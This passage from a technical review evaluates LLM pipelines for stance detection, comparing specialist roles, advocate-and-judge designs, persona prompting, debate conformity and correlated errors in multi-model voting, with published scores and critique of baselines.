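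| Pragmatic Expert | −1.2 / −1.8 / −2.4 | −1.1 / −1.5 / −1.6 | −0.7 / −1.5 / −1.8 |
| All three | −6.7 / −5.9 / −8.6 | −6.5 / −4.9 / −7.1 | −5.0 / −3.8 / −7.4 |

The Knowledge Expert matters most on the two English datasets, and the Label Expert matters most on the Weibo events. The Weibo result fits the design, because it is hard to say what Favor means for those events. However, removing the Knowledge Expert also leaves the other two experts with the unfiltered background, so the measured effect combines the value of its filtering with the value of its own analysis.

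To test the filter separately, Zhang and colleagues added an equal amount of irrelevant text to the background. With the Knowledge Expert, MSME scored 74.3 on SemEval-2016, 84.5 on P-Stance and 66.9 on Weibo-SD, which is 0.4, 0.6 and 1.6 points lower than with clean background. Without the Knowledge Expert, it scored 70.1, 79.8 and 60.7, which is 1.7, 1.5 and 4.4 points lower than with clean background and no Knowledge Expert. So the filter works on irrelevant text, but that is the easy case, and the test doesn't show whether the filter would remove a relevant passage that takes a side.

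The Pragmatic Expert is the least useful of the three, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to many posts containing no rhetoric. They used a vote among three models to identify the rhetorical posts, which made up about half of SemEval-2016, 70% of P-Stance and 81% of Weibo-SD. They report that a human check of a tenth of the posts agreed closely with the vote, but give no agreement figure. On the rhetorical posts, a pipeline with only the Pragmatic Expert beat one with no experts by 4.3, 4.6 and 8.1 points respectively.

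Those gains are hard to reconcile with the overall scores. An 8.1-point gain on 81% of the Weibo comments should raise the overall score by roughly 6.5 points if the other comments stayed the same, but the Pragmatic Expert alone raised it by only 1.7. On P-Stance, the expected gain is about 3.2 points and the actual gain was 1.5. This is only a rough check, because F1 scores for parts of a dataset don't average exactly into the score for the whole. Still, the most likely explanation is that the Pragmatic Expert made the labels worse on literal posts, as one would expect if it detects irony too readily.

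*MM-StanceDet* (2026) labels posts that contain pictures, with one specialist for the text and another for the image. The image specialist uses information that the text specialist doesn't see, whereas the roles in COLA all read the same tweet. Adding the image specialist to the text specialist raised macro-F1 from 67.5 to 68.9 on one test and from 63.3 to 68.4 on another.

### How much the baseline matters

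In the scores given earlier, preparation accounts for a little over half of MSME's gain over the bare prompt on each dataset. The experts and the judge add the remaining 6.7 points on SemEval-2016, 5.9 on P-Stance and 8.6 on Weibo-SD.

Zhang and colleagues mark the bare-prompt scores as their own runs but don't name the model. It was presumably GPT-3.5, the "standard model" in their experiments. If they used another model, the gain attributed to preparation would be wrong, but the gain attributed to the experts and the judge would still hold, because they name the model used in the role tests.

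A bigger problem is that the bare prompt performs very differently from paper to paper. The table shows the scores three papers report for what each describes as GPT-3.5 with a simple prompt, next to COLA's scores. The targets in the last three rows are from P-Stance, and the others are from SemEval-2016.

| Target | Bare prompt in COLA's paper | Bare prompt in MSME's paper | Bare prompt in DEEM's paper | COLA |
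|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atheism | 9.1 | 58.3 | – | 70.8 |
| Climate | 31.1 | 51.1 | – | 65.5 |
| Feminist movement | 44.7 | 62.3 | – | 63.4 |
| Clinton | 68.7 | 65.0 | – | 81.7 |
| Abortion | 51.5 | 60.8 | – | 71.0 |
| Trump | 62.9 | 67.3 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| Biden | 80.0 | 78.2 | 82.5 | 84.0 |
| Sanders | 71.5 | 71.6 | 79.4 | 79.7 |

On the five SemEval-2016 targets, COLA's average gain is 29 points over the bare prompt in its own paper and 11 points over the bare prompt in MSME's paper. On P-Stance, COLA scores 12 points higher than its own baseline but less than 2 points higher than DEEM's. DEEM's bare prompt averages 81.7 on P-Stance, higher than the 79.2 that MSME scores with background and definitions but no experts.

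The 9.1 on Atheism is the strangest of these scores. A model that always answered Against would score 42.1 on the same test tweets. A model has to miss about nine in ten of the Against tweets to score 9.1, so GPT-3.5 probably answered Neutral almost every time, or gave answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Lan and colleagues conclude that language models struggle with abstract targets when used directly. But Flan-UL2, an open model from Google, scored 57.5 on Atheism without COLA in the same paper, so the low score probably comes from how GPT-3.5 responded to that particular prompt.

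Several things could explain the other differences. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and only Wang and colleagues name the one they used. Prompt wording also differs. P-Stance has no Neutral tweets, so a model can't lose points by answering Neutral if its prompt offers only Favor and Against, as one of the simple prompts in DEEM's paper does. The pipelines may still work, but COLA's 29-point gain reflects a weak baseline as much as it reflects COLA.

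Specialist prompts add less when the baseline is better. Lan and colleagues also ran COLA on Flan-UL2, which averaged 65.5 over the six SemEval-2016 targets without COLA and 68.2 with it. Most of that 2.7-point gain came from the climate and atheism targets. COLA had added more than 25 points to their GPT-3.5 baseline. MSME's experts also added less to DeepSeek-R1 than to GPT-3.5 on all three datasets, though the difference was smaller.

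DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, is the newest model in these role tests, but some researchers have since used newer ones. *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Adaptive Worker Allocation for Stance Detection* (2026) describes SMART-D, a pipeline in which a manager prompt works with several worker prompts, and evaluates it with Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.3 and Mistral 3.2. One model plays every role in a run, so the results don't include any benefit from mixing models. The roles differ only in their prompts and in decoding settings, such as how much randomness the model uses when choosing words. A comparison of roles would still need to hold the decoding settings constant, since a worker that samples more freely will give more varied answers whatever its role.

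### Persona or sub-task

A researcher could test whether the persona helps by deleting the opening line, such as "you are a linguist", and keeping the rest of the prompt. Neither COLA's paper nor MSME's includes that test. The closest test on stance is in DEEM's paper, which kept the discussion format and changed only the speakers' names. The scores below are F-avg on tweets about two politicians at once.

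| Method | Trump and Clinton | Trump and Cruz | Clinton and Sanders | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two labelled examples, one answer | 76.6 | 78.2 | 72.8 | 75.9 |
| Two labelled examples, vote over three answers | 76.3 | 80.1 | 76.7 | 77.7 |
| Discussion between "Person A", "B" and "C" | 77.2 | 79.0 | 77.0 | 77.7 |
| Discussion between "Expert A", "B" and "C" | 78.6 | 78.7 | 76.7 | 78.0 |
| DEEM's retrieved professions | 81.7 | 80.7 | 83.5 | 82.0 |

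A discussion between three anonymous people did as well as a vote over three answers. Calling them experts added 0.3 points, which is too small to matter on test sets of 263 to 355 tweets. Giving them specific professions added another 4 points, mostly on the Clinton and Sanders tweets. The word "expert" therefore seems to add little, but a well-chosen profession may help. A name like "immigration expert" gives the model a hint about the tweet's topic, so it is partly a sub-task. DEEM's professions also come from labelled tweets, and the anonymous speakers did not have that help.

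McLaren and colleagues also found that a generic expert persona made almost no difference. One of their tasks, rating speakers' approval of EU proposals, is close to stance detection.

Most of the other evidence on personas comes from tasks with a single correct answer. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the persona helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks. The best result came from Llama 3.1 70B, which improved on 37% of the tasks and got worse on none when another model chose an expert in the specific subject of each question. Gemma 2 27B got worse on 22% of the tasks, twice as many as it improved on, when the experts were very narrow. Experts matched to each question helped more than one fixed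 expert per task, which agrees with the DEEM result.

They also gave the models irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour. The worst of these details changed accuracy significantly on 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model, and some drops were close to 30 percentage points. Larger models were no more robust to these details. The name in a prompt such as "You are Alice, a careful political analyst" may therefore add noise.

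Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 4*, found that expert personas don't reliably improve accuracy on difficult academic questions, and that personas from the wrong field sometimes reduce it. They recommend task-specific instructions. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* that when language models first came out, people expected personas to help, "but it matters less today". Guidance from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often still recommends assigning a role.

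Personas can also reduce accuracy. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) report that accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. On a test of writing and conversation, expert personas raised scores for extracting information by 0.65 points out of 10 and lowered scores for coding by the same amount. Their explanation is that a persona strengthens what a model learned from instruction training, such as format and tone, but interferes with recall of facts. If so, a persona could both help and hurt stance labelling, because the model has to follow a codebook and also recall facts such as who Bernie Sanders is.

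Hu and colleagues found that any persona, relevant or not, raised scores on reasoning, coding and science questions in models trained on the output of a reasoning model. They attribute the gain to the longer prompt rather than to expertise. A role in a stance pipeline could raise scores in the same way, so a test of the role needs a control prompt of similar length.

Expert roles affect open-ended answers differently. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 questions with no role and with an expert role assigned in three ways, and another model graded the answers out of 5. The average score was 4.390 without a role and between 4.349 and 4.382 with one. The roles raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to as high as 3.92 but lowered clarity from 4.90 to as low as 4.51, while accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.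 In a staged pipeline, the final judge would therefore read longer, more professional-sounding analyses that give no better grounds for a label.

*Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (2026) comes closer to contested text because people judge its material differently. It compared two ways of labelling the feelings that 50 city images evoke. In one, 1,200 agents with different personas each rated every image once. In the other, the same model labelled each image five times without a persona, and the most common answer became the label. The five plain runs agreed with the human labels as well as the personas or better on all four versions of the task, with F1 up to 0.124 higher. The study used only 50 items, and they were images rather than posts, but the personas did not improve agreement despite supplying about 1,194 ratings per image.

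The evidence for the sub-tasks is better, although it comes mostly from MSME. Zhang and colleagues put all the experts' work and the final decision into a single prompt, which scored 71.8 on SemEval-2016, 79.8 on P-Stance and 63.4 on Weibo-SD. These scores were 3.8, 0.6 and 3.5 points higher than when the model got only the background and definitions. Running the experts and the judge as separate calls added another 2.9, 5.3 and 5.1 points. Spelling out the sub-tasks therefore helps somewhat even in one call, but both versions included the personas, and separate calls also give the model more room to reason. Until someone tests these factors separately, it makes sense to write the sub-task in detail, match it to what is hard about the target, and leave out the persona unless it improves labels on the researcher's own texts.

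### What the extra calls cost

COLA makes seven model calls per text, or six when there are only two labels, as in P-Stance. MSME makes four per text, for three experts and a judge, plus one call per target to define the labels and one web search. DEEM makes one call per new text, but first runs the model once on every training tweet, about 17,000 calls for P-Stance.

Labelling 100,000 posts on one target takes 100,000 calls with a single prompt, about 400,000 with MSME and 700,000 with COLA. The later calls also cost more than the early ones because their prompts include the earlier analyses. Each COLA advocate's prompt, for example, includes all three. Waiting time grows less than cost because both pipelines can finish in three rounds if the independent prompts run at the same time.

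MSME's preparation adds little computation per post beyond a longer prompt, and it supplies more than half of the gain. The experts and the judge then quadruple the number of calls and add the remaining 6 to 9 points on GPT-3.5 and 4 to 7 points on DeepSeek-R1. Keeping only the Knowledge Expert gives between a third and two-thirds of that gain, depending on the model and the dataset, with one or two calls per post.

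Batching is another way to save money. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, describes CoVer, which reasons about several texts in one call, then uses a small model to check the reasoning for consistency and combine the predictions. According to the survey, this greatly reduces the number of calls without lowering accuracy. The savings could pay for running the prepared prompt on several models or for more human labels. A researcher should compare both options with the full set of roles on a few hundred posts before labelling the rest.

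## The deciding step: advocates, debate and a final judge

After the specialist prompts write their analyses, a pipeline has to combine them into one label. Having each specialist name a label and counting the votes takes the least compute. COLA and MSME use a judge instead, and COLA runs its advocates before the judge. These extra calls run for every post, so it matters how much they improve on a vote.

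### COLA's advocates

In COLA's middle stage, which Lan and colleagues call a debate, the advocates argue separately and never answer one another. Each label has its own advocate, whose prompt contains the tweet and the three analyses and tells the model that it believes the tweet takes that stance. The model must pick the three pieces of evidence from the analyses that best support the stance and argue for it. After this single round, the judge prompt presents the tweet, the target and the three arguments, and asks for one of the three labels and nothing else. It leaves out the analyses, so any fact in them that no advocate used never reaches the judge.

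For the invented post from earlier, "Gutted. They scrapped the congestion charge and the school road is choking again," the advocate for Favor can point out that the writer is upset about the repeal, blames it for the traffic, and implies with "again" that the charge had worked. The advocate for Against can cite little except gloomy words near the target's name. The judge only has to recognise which argument explains the post best, not work out how the complaint relates to the charge.

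Lan and colleagues measured what the advocates add by removing them and giving the analyses straight to the judge. The table shows F-avg on the SemEval-2016 targets with GPT-3.5.

| Target | Full COLA | No advocates | Change | Bare prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 68.5 | 64.7 | −3.8 | 62.5 |
| Clinton | 81.7 | 74.9 | −6.8 | 68.7 |
| Feminist movement | 63.4 | 62.5 | −0.9 | 44.7 |
| Abortion | 71.0 | 39.2 | −31.8 | 51.5 |
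| Atheism | 70.8 | 59.6 | −11.2 | 9.1 |
| Climate | 67.5 | 53.4 | −14.1 | 31.1 |
| Mean | 70.5 | 59.1 | −11.4 | 44.6 |

The advocates add 11.4 points on average, three times as much as the analysts. Lan and colleagues attribute the large losses without them on abortion, climate and atheism to how abstract these targets are. A tweet about Clinton usually attacks or praises her or her party, while a tweet about abortion may mention only rights, babies or scripture. The model then has to link the tweet to the target, and the advocates make it try. Two of the three analysts are not given the target, so without advocates the judge has to make that link alone.

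This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The feminist movement is as abstract as the other three, yet it loses less than a point. On abortion, the judge with only the analyses scored 12 points below the bare prompt, so the analyses lowered the score until the advocates used them. Another possible explanation is that GPT-3.5 defaults to Neutral when the link isn't obvious, as it probably did in the bare-prompt test on atheism. An advocate for each label makes Neutral one option among three instead of the default. Counting how often the judge answers Neutral with and without advocates would help distinguish the two explanations. If the second one is right, a newer model that defaults to Neutral less often would gain less from advocates.

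A drawback of this design is that an advocate has to find three pieces of evidence even when the tweet gives no clue to the writer's stance, so the judge always reads a confident case for Favor and another for Against. The resulting mistakes on Neutral tweets lower F-avg only indirectly.

In a separate test, Lan and colleagues asked the judge to add a short explanation to each label, then gave these explanations to GPT-3.5 along with the tweets. GPT-3.5's F-avg rose from 8.1 to 61.9 on atheism and from 24.7 to 54.5 on climate, which they take as evidence that the explanations are clear and logical. But the explanations usually reveal COLA's answer. One printed example ends with the statement that the tweet's wording indicates a stance against Clinton. GPT-3.5 could reach these scores by copying the answer, so the test is weak evidence that the reasoning is good.

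### MSME's judge against a vote

MSME has no advocates. Its judge prompt contains the post, the target, the label definitions, and the background facts that the Knowledge Expert kept, with the conclusion drawn from each. It also contains the Label Expert's chosen claim and analysis, and the Pragmatic Expert's account of the rhetoric and the writer's intent. The judge has to combine the three analyses, make its own, and return a stance with its reasoning. The simplified version that Zhang and colleagues print includes the Knowledge Expert's and the Pragmatic Expert's reasons but not the labels they chose.

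All three experts pointed to Against for the volcano tweet. The judge mostly restates their analyses one after another and returns the same label, worded as the claim that climate change is not a real concern. A judge can improve on a vote only when the experts disagree, or when they agree and are wrong.

Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of using the same three experts with GPT-3.5: a single prompt that did all the expert work and made the decision, a majority vote over the experts' separate labels, and a judge that read the experts' analyses.

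| Deciding step | Calls per post | SemEval-2016 | P-Stance | Weibo-SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one prompt | 1 | 71.8 | 79.8 | 63.4 |
| Majority vote of the experts | 3 | 74.1 | 83.9 | 66.8 |
| Final judge | 4 | 74.7 | 85.1 | 68.5 |

The judge's F1 is higher than the vote's by 0.6 points on SemEval, 1.2 on P-Stance and 1.7 on Weibo. If accuracy changed by about as much as F1, that is roughly 7 of the 1,249 SemEval tweets, 26 of the 2,156 P-Stance tweets and 29 of the 1,698 Weibo comments. A simple vote among the experts already provides between two-thirds and four-fifths of the gain from using separate calls. The scores are averages of three runs at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, so they show that the model is consistent but not that the gap would hold on other posts.

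The judge's advantage is largest on the Weibo events, where the labels are hardest to apply, as one would expect if it does help. The judge also avoids the three-way ties that can occur when three experts vote among three labels. But the judge does little for Neutral, where the full MSME has an F1 of 60.5 on SemEval-2016 and 54.6 on Weibo-SD, compared with 59.7 and 52.9 for the Label Expert alone.

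A researcher could save model calls by running the judge only on posts where the experts disagree. This keeps most of the benefit if the judge rarely overrules the experts when they all agree.

### Workers that explain without naming a label

SMART-D, from *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Adaptive Worker Allocation for Stance Detection*, goes further than MSME in keeping labels away from the judge. The model first receives a manager prompt with instructions to rate a tweet as simple, medium or complex, choose three to seven workers, and write a prompt for each. One worker might look for sarcasm and another for attacks on the target's allies. Each worker writes two to four sentences of reasoning and must not name a label. The model then receives a second manager prompt, with instructions to compare the explanations, give more weight to those that cite the tweet's words, discount speculation and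 general sentiment, and choose the label. The whole process takes five to nine model calls per tweet.

The tests used SemEval-2016, P-Stance and a set of 800 tweets about four COVID-19 targets: Anthony Fauci, face masks, stay-at-home orders and school closures. The table shows macro-F1 for one plain prompt, for a single worker followed by the manager, and for the full design.

| Model and method | COVID-19 | SemEval-2016 | P-Stance |
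|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, plain prompt | 82.1 | 80.1 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, one worker | 85.2 | 82.6 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, SMART-D | 86.1 | 82.8 | 86.8 |
| Llama 3.3, plain prompt | 69.8 | 80.2 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.3, one worker | 79.5 | 81.9 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.3, SMART-D | 81.3 | 82.9 | 86.0 |
| Mistral 3.2, plain prompt | 67.8 | 77.2 | 81.9 |
| Mistral 3.2, one worker | 74.6 | 78.0 | 82.9 |
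| Mistral 3.2, SMART-D | 76.0 | 80.8 | 85.5 |

SMART-D gains between 4 and 12 points on the COVID-19 tweets and about 3 on SemEval-2016. On P-Stance, it helps only Mistral, the smallest model, and slightly lowers the scores of the other two. The paper's explanation is that P-Stance tweets state their position openly, so extra reasoning adds little and can introduce doubt. The missing Neutral label probably contributes too.

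Nearly all of the COVID-19 gain comes from the school closures target, where Llama rises from 38.2 to 82.5, Mistral from 41.2 to 70.5 and Gemini from 76.0 to 87.4. On the other three targets, the average gain is between 0.6 and 1.5 points. Llama's initial score of 38 suggests that it misinterpreted the label, perhaps by reading Favor as support for schools rather than for closing them. SMART-D's printed prompts contain no label definitions, so one sentence defining Favor might have produced much of this gain without any extra calls.

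A single worker also accounts for about four-fifths of the COVID-19 gain for all three models. Letting the manager choose the number of workers for each tweet did not clearly help either. The best fixed number beat the manager's choice in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, though this comparison slightly favours the fixed number because it was picked after the scores were known. It is also doubtful that the manager judges difficulty well. With Gemini, it assigned more workers to the P-Stance tweets, where they didn't help, than to the COVID-19 tweets, where they did (an average of 4.5 against 3.6).

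The most useful finding is that the manager probably does better when the workers give reasons without naming a label. On the COVID-19 tweets, workers who gave only a label and then voted did worse than a plain prompt on every model. When they also gave reasons, voting scored 85.3 with Gemini, 73.0 with Llama and 71.2 with Mistral. Adding a manager to read those reasons changed the scores by −0.3, +2.1 and +1.2 points, about as small a difference as the judge's edge in MSME. The full design also has a manager, but its workers name no labels and their number varies. It reached 86.1, 81.3 and 76.0. Varying the number made little difference in the other test, so removing the labels is the likelier cause of Llama's six-point gain over the previous version. A worker that has already chosen a label will tend to write reasons for it, which leaves the manager little to weigh except the number of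 votes for each label.

The quality of the explanations seems to matter more than the quality of the judge. When the manager could choose workers from all three models, Mistral's score as manager rose from 76.0 to 85.2, close to Gemini's best. Gemini's and Llama's scores fell by 4.0 and 2.5 points, presumably because some of their workers were now weaker.

These results don't show that SMART-D beats MSME, although the paper draws that conclusion for SemEval-2016. Its tables compare SMART-D's macro-F1, which includes Neutral, with MSME's F-avg, which doesn't. On P-Stance, where the two measures are the same, one plain prompt to Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.6, while MSME's best score was 86.1, with GPT-4o. Replacing the model therefore raised the score more than adding three experts and a judge to an older one.

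One of the printed successes also shows how much these scores depend on the reference labels. A tweet tags Nancy Pelosi and three other members of Congress and says only "Back to work!" The target is stay-at-home orders. The plain prompt returned Against, and SMART-D returned None, the reference label. But the manager's own planning note described the phrase as a strong sign of opposition to such measures, and a careful reader could easily agree. On contested text, a more cautious judge can look more accurate just because the annotators were cautious too.

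### Checking a verdict and merging opinions

*MM-StanceDet*, the pipeline for posts with pictures, has the judge check its own reasoning before choosing a label. Advocates first argue for each stance over three rounds. The judge then reads their arguments together with the analyses of the text, the image and any conflict between the two. It has to look for inconsistencies and weak reasoning in its tentative conclusion, including signs that it overlooked a conflict between image and text. Removing this check lowered macro-F1, though removing the specialist analyses lowered it more. The check is part of the judge's prompt, so the model has to catch its own mistakes.

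*Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety and Usefulness of Large Language Models* (Do, Duong and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general way to combine specialists. It adapts the Nominal Group Technique, a procedure from the 1970s for group decisions in which members write down their ideas alone, share them in turn, discuss them, and vote. Working alone at first keeps early or confident speakers from shaping everyone else's ideas.

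In the model version, one prompt names three experts suited to the question, and the model answers separately as each of them. A single further prompt then works through seven steps:

1. list the points that more than half of the experts agree on
2. list the points on which they conflict
3. resolve the conflicts, using the agreed points as a guide
4. list the points that only one expert raised
5. collect the points from steps 1, 3 and 4
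6. write a combined answer
7. choose the best of the combined answer and the three originals

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, ChatGPT gave truthful answers 89.4% of the time with this method, 80.7% with one expert persona and 68.1% with a plain prompt. A fine-tuned version of ChatGPT graded the answers. Asking the model to combine the three answers before choosing the best gave 82.4%, so the detailed steps added about seven percentage points. Leaving out the list of agreed points lowered the score by 3.9 percentage points, while leaving out the final choice lowered it by only 0.9. Three experts did better than five or ten.

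The method can preserve a minority view. On a question about a superstition, two of the three experts answered in terms of bad luck, and the third said the superstition has no real effect. The combined answer kept the third expert's point, which a vote would have lost, and was correct.

Do and colleagues built this method for open-ended answers, and they caution that the steps may be unnecessary for short ones. A good answer to one of their examples, whether it is ethical to eat meat, can include several viewpoints, but a stance label can express only one. If one expert reads a post as Favor and another as Against, no label combines the two, and a prompt that asks for a compromise may well produce Neutral. That would be wrong, because Neutral means that the post shows no stance, not that its readers disagree. The first four steps are still useful for contested posts, because the lists of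 agreed and conflicting points would show a human checker exactly where the readings differ.

### When debaters give way

Models tend to agree with whatever they are shown, which is called sycophancy. This is a risk in real debates, where models read one another's answers and revise their own, but COLA's single round avoids it. Most experiments on this use several rounds of debate and questions with one right answer, so they are indirect evidence about stance pipelines that run only once.

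In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) ran five-round debates between two or three copies of Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, on general-knowledge exam questions and commonsense questions. They measured how often the debaters failed to end in agreement on the right answer when they had disagreed at the start and at least one had been right. Two Llama debaters failed in 86.4% of these cases on the commonsense questions. Their accuracy on all the commonsense questions was 83.7%, compared with 85.0% for one Llama answering alone.

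Adding a judge cut the failure rate to 41.2% and raised accuracy to 85.3%. Part of the drop in failures comes from how failure is defined, because a debate that ends in disagreement counts as a failure and a judge always has to choose. Judges in the two-debater tests failed 36% to 46% of the time, only somewhat better than the 50% expected from a coin toss when one of the two debaters is right.

Yao and colleagues found that judges tended to fail more often when they echoed the debaters instead of reasoning independently. They had GPT-5 mini score this echoing, and the score's correlation with the judge's failure rate was 0.64. The equivalent correlation for debaters was 0.90. But prompts that made a judge more agreeable or more independent hardly changed accuracy, so telling a judge to reason independently is probably not enough to make it more accurate.

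Debate did help in some settings. Two Qwen models and one Llama model reached 73.0% on the exam questions without a judge and 74.2% with one, compared with 66.5% for the better model alone. A vote on the three opening answers would have been a fairer baseline, since it would separate the gain from discussion from the gain from having three answers. Debates usually went worst when the prompts made all the debaters agreeable, and the best ones often mixed agreeable and stubborn debaters.

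In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested larger groups of smaller models, with ten copies of the same 7- or 8-billion-parameter model answering hard mathematics and science questions over three rounds. Debaters adopted the majority's answer up to 85.5% of the time, and up to 70.0% of correct answers became wrong after a debater read the others' reasoning. Agreement within a group rose as high as 90.1% while accuracy fell below the baselines. Debaters conformed strongly even when they saw only two other answers.

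Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debate with letting each copy revise its answer without seeing anyone else's. Revising alone was at least as accurate, and debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text. They also found that the right answer was often present in the group but outvoted. It was present up to 32.3 percentage points more often than it won the vote. That gap overstates what a better judge could recover, because ten attempts at a four-option question will often include the right answer by luck. They tested only identical small models without roles, so the results may not carry over to specialist panels or to the much stronger models of late 2026.

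Some of this conformity depends on who gave an answer and not on what it said. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, measured how often a debater who disagreed with a peer switched to the peer's answer, and how often it kept its own. They model a debater's belief in each answer as a number. Reading an answer adds a weight to that number, and the weight can differ for the debater's own earlier answer and for a peer's. The probability of giving an answer is its share of the total, so the gap between switching and keeping is:

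gap = [(belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (peer's weight − own weight)] / total belief after reading

Suppose a debater starts with a belief of 2 in each answer, and gives a peer's answer a weight of 4 and its own a weight of 1. The beliefs and weights add up to 9, so the chance of switching is 6/9, the chance of keeping its answer is 3/9, and the gap is 0.33. This gap comes entirely from the weights, not from the arguments. When the debaters are copies of the same model, the difference in beliefs should average out to zero over many questions, so a large average gap suggests that the identity weights are causing it.

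For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on general-knowledge questions, the gap fell from 0.608 to 0.024 when Choi and colleagues removed the markers showing which answer was the debater's own and which was the peer's. Most models favoured the peer's answer, although a small Mistral model favoured its own on school mathematics. Removing the markers reduces this bias but does not necessarily make the debater's answers correct.

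Choi and colleagues studied only debaters, but titles may also sway a judge. MSME's judge prompt presents its material under headings such as "Knowledge Expert", and a model could give that analysis extra weight because of the name. COLA's judge always reads the argument for Favor first, and this order could also sway it. Removing the titles and shuffling the order is an easy test. If many labels change as a result, the judge is responding to something other than the evidence.

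Specialists are less likely to conform to one another in one-pass pipelines. COLA's advocates can't give way because the prompt fixes their position, and SMART-D's workers never see one another's explanations. MSME's experts share only the background facts that the Knowledge Expert kept. The specialists can still agree on a wrong label when the same model makes the same mistake in every role.

With contested text, conformity also removes disagreement among the specialists, which a researcher may want to treat as a sign that a post is ambiguous. This happens whether or not the debate improves the label, so a pipeline with several rounds should save each specialist's label from before the debate.

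## Voting, weighted votes and the problem of shared errors

A majority vote over MSME's three experts scored within two points of a final judge and used one fewer model call per post. Many researchers also put the same question to several different models and take the most common answer. Extra votes improve the labels only if the voters tend to make mistakes on different texts.

### What independent voters would achieve

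The case for voting rests on the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose three annotators independently choose between two labels, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right when all three are right (0.7³, or 34.3%) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%), so it is right 78.4% of the time. With nine such annotators the figure is 90.1%, and it approaches 100% as more join. Voting lowers accuracy if the annotators are usually wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, as might happen with sarcastic posts, the majority of three is right 35.2% of the time.

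The theorem assumes that the annotators' mistakes are independent given a text's correct label, so knowing that one annotator is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is. If three copies of a model are each right 70% of the time and always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also right 70% of the time.

Real models' errors fall somewhere between independent and identical. To measure how much two models share errors, a researcher lists 1 for each text a model gets wrong and 0 for each text it gets right, then computes the correlation between the two models' lists. If each model is wrong on 30 of 100 texts and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 9 of the same texts. If both are wrong on 17, the correlation is 0.38.

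The mean correlation over all pairs of models gives the effective number of votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean error correlation)

Here k is the number of voters. The formula comes from survey sampling, where interviews with five people from one household yield less information than interviews with five strangers. Averaging k independent scores divides their variance by k, but averaging correlated scores divides it only by n_eff. Nine judges with a mean error correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise n_eff above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. n_eff measures how much information the votes contain and does not translate directly into accuracy.

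### Nine models on the same texts

The figure of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. The models labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose between two hypotheses. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common one was used as the reference label.

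| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the nine-model vote (%) | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 |
| Accuracy of the best single model (%) | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 |
| Simulated accuracy with independent votes (%) | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 |

For the simulation, Kohli estimated each model's confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each answer for each correct label, separately for items with low, medium and high human disagreement. The program then drew nine independent votes per item from these matrices. The last row therefore shows how a panel of equally accurate models would perform if their errors were independent. The real panel fell short of that by 22.0, 14.0 and 7.6 points. Differences in difficulty explained about 7% of the MNLI gap with three levels of difficulty and 13.5%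 with ten. Finer levels might explain more, so the gap is only an estimate of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

On MNLI, all nine models agreed on 319 items and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). Nine independent voters as accurate as these models would almost never all choose the same wrong label, so unanimity is weaker evidence than it looks. When at least one model disagreed, the majority was right 63.1% of the time.

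Using models from different companies barely helped. Pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of labels and raising the temperature changed almost nothing. Step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. The first five models supplied about 90% of the panel's effective votes. On MNLI, accuracy rose slightly when Kohli dropped any one of six models.

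In some of these shared errors, the models may have chosen a reading that a minority of people also chose. All nine models missed the reference label on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of those came from the third of items with the most human disagreement. On average, 35.3% of people had chosen the panel's answer on those 51 items. But ambiguity can't explain all of the shared errors, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

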